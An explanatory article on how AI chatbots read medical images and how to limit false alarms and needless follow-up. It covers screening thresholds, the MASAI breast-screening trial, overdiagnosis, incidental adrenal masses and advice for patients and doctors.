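The most direct way to reduce false alarms and needless follow-up is to scan fewer people at low risk. Kierans and colleagues report that whole-body MRI finds cancer in 5–10% of people with certain inherited cancer syndromes, several times the rate in people without symptoms, so an alarm in this group is more likely to be right. Thomas Kwee, a Dutch radiologist, told RSNA that the Netherlands does not allow whole-body MRI for screening healthy people. But a national ban doesn't stop people from being scanned abroad, and four of the six clinics that scanned Prescan's Dutch customers were in Germany. Any restriction also means that a few seemingly healthy people with cancer will find out later.

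Kierans and colleagues suggest first giving people a blood test for many cancers, then scanning only those with a positive or unclear result. The best of these tests are negative in more than 98% of people without cancer but detect only 25–40% of early cancers. Among 1,000 people, ten of whom have an early cancer, about 23 would get a scan, but the blood test would miss six to eight of the ten cancers.

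At Weill Cornell, a nurse practitioner phones every customer before the scan. She explains what it can and cannot detect, warns that it may lead to more tests, and says that nobody has shown it to reduce deaths among people at average risk. The department also briefs family doctors on common findings and on the scan's weakness at detecting colon cancer and lung nodules. Nobody has measured whether these conversations reduce follow-up, and they are affordable partly because the programme is small. A chatbot could give much of the same information at almost no cost. For example, before reading a spine MRI, it could mention that worn discs are normal in middle age.

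### During the reading

Some ways of asking an AI model for a reading reduced errors in the tests described earlier, but each has a drawback. If the user asks about one specific finding, the model may not mention other disease. Supplying age, sex and symptoms helped overall but turned some correct answers into wrong ones. When several models had to agree, they missed many real findings. If a model declines to answer, the user still needs a doctor.

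Researchers wrote the prompts in all these tests. Laypeople may do worse, since participants in the British chatbot trial often left important symptoms out of their first message.

Scientific American's *A third of Americans say they’ve asked AI to decode their medical results* includes other tips, such as telling the chatbot to act as a doctor or to re-examine its own reasoning. These may help with symptoms, but they seem less promising for images. The RadLE researchers told every model to act as a radiologist, and most still did poorly. Extra reasoning barely improved GPT-5's score.

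Earlier scans help radiologists avoid some needless follow-up. Kierans and colleagues cite a study of more than 1,000 reports on abdominal scans, in which checking earlier images would have avoided 4.1% of the recommendations for more imaging or treatment. In more than half of these cases the relevant earlier scan was of a different type, and in nearly a third it was of a different part of the body. It can therefore help patients to look for old scans of other types and other body parts too.

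It is less clear whether earlier scans help AI. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a Norwegian study of 30,724 three-dimensional mammograms in which adding earlier scans did not significantly change the accuracy of a commercial AI system. That system estimates the risk of breast cancer, so earlier scans might still help a chatbot judge whether a lump is new.

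It is probably safest to ask AI to explain the radiologist's written report without uploading the images. *Patient-Friendly AI-Generated Summaries of Radiology Reports*, a 2026 handout from the American College of Radiology (ACR), notes that such summaries can contain mistakes but do not involve a new reading of the scan. The summary will also repeat anything the radiologist got wrong. RSNA's *Using AI Could Help Patients Understand Radiology Reports* describes a study that tried this approach with lay volunteers who imagined they were patients. They all received the same reports, so the study cannot show how people react to news about their own bodies.

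Developers could also make a model stricter when the user is healthy. Suppose that at least one alarm in ten should be right. Rearranging the PPV formula gives the highest false-positive rate that would achieve this:

sensitivity × prevalence × (1 − PPV) ÷ (PPV × (1 − prevalence)).

With a sensitivity of 80%, the limit on the false-alarm rate is 3.6% for healthy users, if one in 200 has the disease, and 80% for people with suspicious symptoms, if one in ten does. All nine models in the October 2026 test exceeded 3.6%, so they would fail this standard for healthy users but could easily meet it for people with symptoms. A model adjusted to raise fewer false alarms would miss more disease. There seems to be no published test of a chatbot adjusted this way, and users cannot rely on making the adjustment themselves, since explicit warnings did not stop the newest models from reporting erased lesions.

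### After the reading

How patients receive a result affects what they do next. *When Patients Read Radiology Reports First* (Hardner, 2026) reports that patients open 44% of radiology reports before the ordering doctor has seen them. Kierans and colleagues describe a woman whose whole-body MRI report arrived at 8:30 p.m. and mentioned a "splenic artery aneurysm". She searched online, concluded she had a 10% chance of imminent death, found nobody to call and drove to an emergency room. Weill Cornell instead sends reassuring reports during working hours, with a plain-language explanation and a phone number.

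Doctors need rules for which findings to leave alone. The ACR's *Incidental Findings* warns that without guidance, doctors may over-test and over-treat findings that carry very little risk. The ACR has published separate recommendations for organs including the lungs, kidneys, pancreas and pituitary gland. In effect, these recommendations sort findings into those to ignore, watch or investigate. Weill Cornell combines some of the ACR's recommendations with other guidelines.

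| Finding on whole-body MRI | Weill Cornell's response |
|---|---|
| Small bright spots in the brain, or worn discs, without symptoms | Ignore |
| Liver spot as bright as fluid | Ignore |
| Slightly complex kidney cyst | Watch, with another MRI in six months |
| Possible solid kidney mass | Investigate with a contrast MRI |
| Thyroid nodule | Investigate with ultrasound |
| Aneurysm in the brain | Refer to a specialist |

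Rules like these do not prevent every needless procedure. In one of Weill Cornell's cases, a 38-year-old had a CT scan, an endoscopy and a biopsy for a stomach lump that turned out to be harmless, misplaced pancreatic tissue. But in another, a patient put off the recommended scan of a 2.1 cm kidney lesion. A year later the lesion measured 3.6 cm, and surgery confirmed that it was cancer.

### A worked example

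Suppose a 55-year-old man has a CT scan without contrast dye for kidney stones. He uploads an image to a chatbot, which reports an adrenal mass that could be cancer that has spread from elsewhere in the body. The mass may well be real, since 3–7% of adults have one. *Management of Incidental Adrenal Masses* (Mayo-Smith, Song and colleagues, 2017) gives the ACR committee's recommendations for what to do next.

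1. **Check the size.** A mass under 1 cm generally needs no follow-up. His measures 2.6 cm.
2. **Look for benign features.** A density of 10 or less on the CT scale almost always means a harmless, fatty growth called an adenoma. His measures 22, so it remains uncertain.
3. **Find earlier scans.** If the mass has not changed for at least a year, it is very likely benign and needs no more imaging. Even an old MRI of the lower back may show it. He has no earlier scans.
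4. **Order a dedicated adrenal CT.** For a patient with no history of cancer, doctors may do this straight away if the mass is between 2 and 4 cm. If it is between 1 and 2 cm, they can consider waiting 12 months.

The dedicated scan measures how quickly contrast dye leaves the mass. For example, the mass might have a density of 22 before the dye, 92 about a minute after it and 47 after 15 minutes.

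Washout = (92 − 47) ÷ (92 − 22) = 64%

A washout of 60% or more indicates an adenoma, so the patient needs no more scans. The doctor may still order hormone tests, because imaging cannot show whether an adenoma is overactive.

If he had previously had cancer, an unclear result might lead to a biopsy or a PET scan, which highlights very active tissue. If he had no history of cancer but the mass measured 4 cm or more and had no benign features, Mayo-Smith and colleagues would recommend removing it.

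In one study of 166 masses, the washout test correctly identified 98% of adenomas and 92% of other masses. Suppose 1,000 patients have the test, ten with cancer and the rest with adenomas. The test would clear about 970 of the adenomas but also one of the cancers, leaving 29 people who need more follow-up. That large reduction requires 1,000 extra CT scans, with their radiation and dye. Checking for an old scan first is much less burdensome.

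Mayo-Smith and colleagues call their recommendations guidance, not formal guidelines, and they relied on their own expertise where evidence was lacking. A chatbot may be able to state these rules but not apply them, because a screenshot usually lacks a reliable size and density. The man in the example could learn more by asking his doctor for those two measurements and whether an older scan shows the same gland.

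### AI in organised breast screening

The strongest evidence that AI can find more cancer without raising more false alarms comes from MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden's national breast screening programme. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the screening results for the full trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) adds data on *interval cancers*, those diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screen.

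In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other, an AI system scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The system also marked suspicious spots, but radiologists were supposed to view the marks only after reading the images on their own.

| Result | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
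| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| All cancers | 420 | 355 |

Screening with AI found 76 more cancers with only seven more false positives, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings. The estimated effect on interval cancers was a 12% reduction, but the true effect could plausibly be anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The trial therefore shows that AI was not much worse, but doesn't establish that it was better.

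Radiologists prevented many false alarms in the study by Hernström and colleagues. The AI system rated 655 mammograms as extra-high risk, and radiologists were told to recall these women unless the alarm was obviously false. They recalled only 38.9% of the women. If they had recalled the other 400 as well, the number of false positives could have risen by about half.

Results from Germany are similar. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* describes a study of 463,094 women there. Radiologists using AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 screens, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled about the same share of women. Because the study looked at routine practice, differences between the groups may explain some of the gain.

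### Were the extra cancers overdiagnosed?

An expert panel argues in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* that the extra cancers found in MASAI suggest a real benefit because most were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. That argument is weak because an overdiagnosed cancer is also likely to be small and localised.

AI-supported screening found more cancers of both aggressive and less aggressive types. It found 16 triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type, compared with six in the other group. It found no more of the lowest-grade *in situ* cancers, which have not invaded nearby tissue, but 33 of the 53 additional invasive cancers were grade I, the least aggressive grade. ScienceBlog's *AI Catches More Breast Cancers and Cuts Radiologist Workload by Nearly Half* notes that finding more *in situ* cancers at screening did not lead to fewer of them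 in the following two years.

The AI group had 65 more cancers diagnosed than the group without AI, according to the counts in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), which helps show how large the overdiagnosis problem could be. If AI had only found cancers that would otherwise have surfaced within two years, the totals should have been about the same. Some of the difference may be due to chance. The other extra cancers would have surfaced later or not at all, and one round of screening cannot show which. If they were early detections, the group without AI should catch up in later rounds.

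Overdiagnosis would also make the AI look more sensitive than it was. Gommers and colleagues report that screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. If all 65 extra cancers were harmless, removing them would lower the AI figure to 77% (273 of 355), roughly halving the improvement. The increase in aggressive cancers makes that worst case unlikely, but some overdiagnosis is probable.

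### What a chatbot lacks

MASAI tested AI within a screening program that had a defined population and a set procedure for following up alarms. Women aged 40 to 74 get regular invitations, so the researchers could estimate how common cancer would be. They calibrated the AI system to put about a tenth of mammograms in each risk group. Women with worrying results went to a clinic, and the researchers later used the cancer registry to identify cancers the screening had missed.

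A programme with these records can calculate how many cancers a threshold would miss before adopting it. Yao and Chae report that if Norwegian radiologists read only the mammograms that AI rated as high risk, they would do about 70% less reading and miss 2.7% of the cancers now found at screening. Officials can decide whether that is acceptable. A chatbot company usually cannot do the same calculation because it does not know how common disease is among the people who upload scans or which alarms proved right.

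MASAI's results may not apply everywhere because the trial covered one country, one AI system and fairly experienced radiologists, as breast radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez points out in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026). The trial also does not support letting a chatbot read mammograms alone.

### What to do with an AI reading

Someone with a worrying AI reading should first check whether the radiologist's report mentions the same finding. If it does, the report's recommendation is a better guide than the chatbot's. If it does not, and the person feels well, it is usually enough at first to message the doctor and ask whether the radiologist looked at that area. Buying another scan or asking the chatbot repeatedly will probably produce more alarms. There may be no report for a photograph of a mole or tooth, so a doctor or dentist needs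 to examine it in person.

A reassuring AI reading is not a good reason to delay care. Sudden chest pain, trouble breathing or weakness on one side of the body needs emergency help, and a new breast lump, blood in the urine or a changing mole needs an appointment. An AI answer is also not a good reason to cancel recommended follow-up or refuse treatment. Scientific American reports that a 75-year-old Seattle man died of a treatable leukaemia after reportedly refusing treatment because AI had wrongly suggested he had a rare complication.

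AI can still help a patient prepare for an appointment. Judith Miller, a 77-year-old from Wisconsin, told the magazine that Claude's explanation of her imaging results helped her take part in decisions with her doctor. But Robert Wachter, a physician in San Francisco, said he may spend the first ten minutes of a 15-minute appointment talking a patient out of a chatbot's advice.

A doctor can save time by asking which images the patient uploaded and what they asked the AI. An answer based on one screenshot and the question "Is this cancer?" deserves little weight. If doubt remains, asking a radiologist to look again at the exact spot is quicker than ordering a new scan and involves no radiation. Where follow-up is sensible, the doctor and patient can agree in advance which result would end it. Someone also has to make sure the follow-up happens. ITN, a trade magazine, describes joint advice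 from American radiologists and emergency doctors that includes systems for tracking it.

Symptoms should count for more than the AI reading, whether that reading is normal or abnormal. A patient with unexplained blood in their urine needs a proper investigation even if the chatbot's reading of the kidneys was normal.
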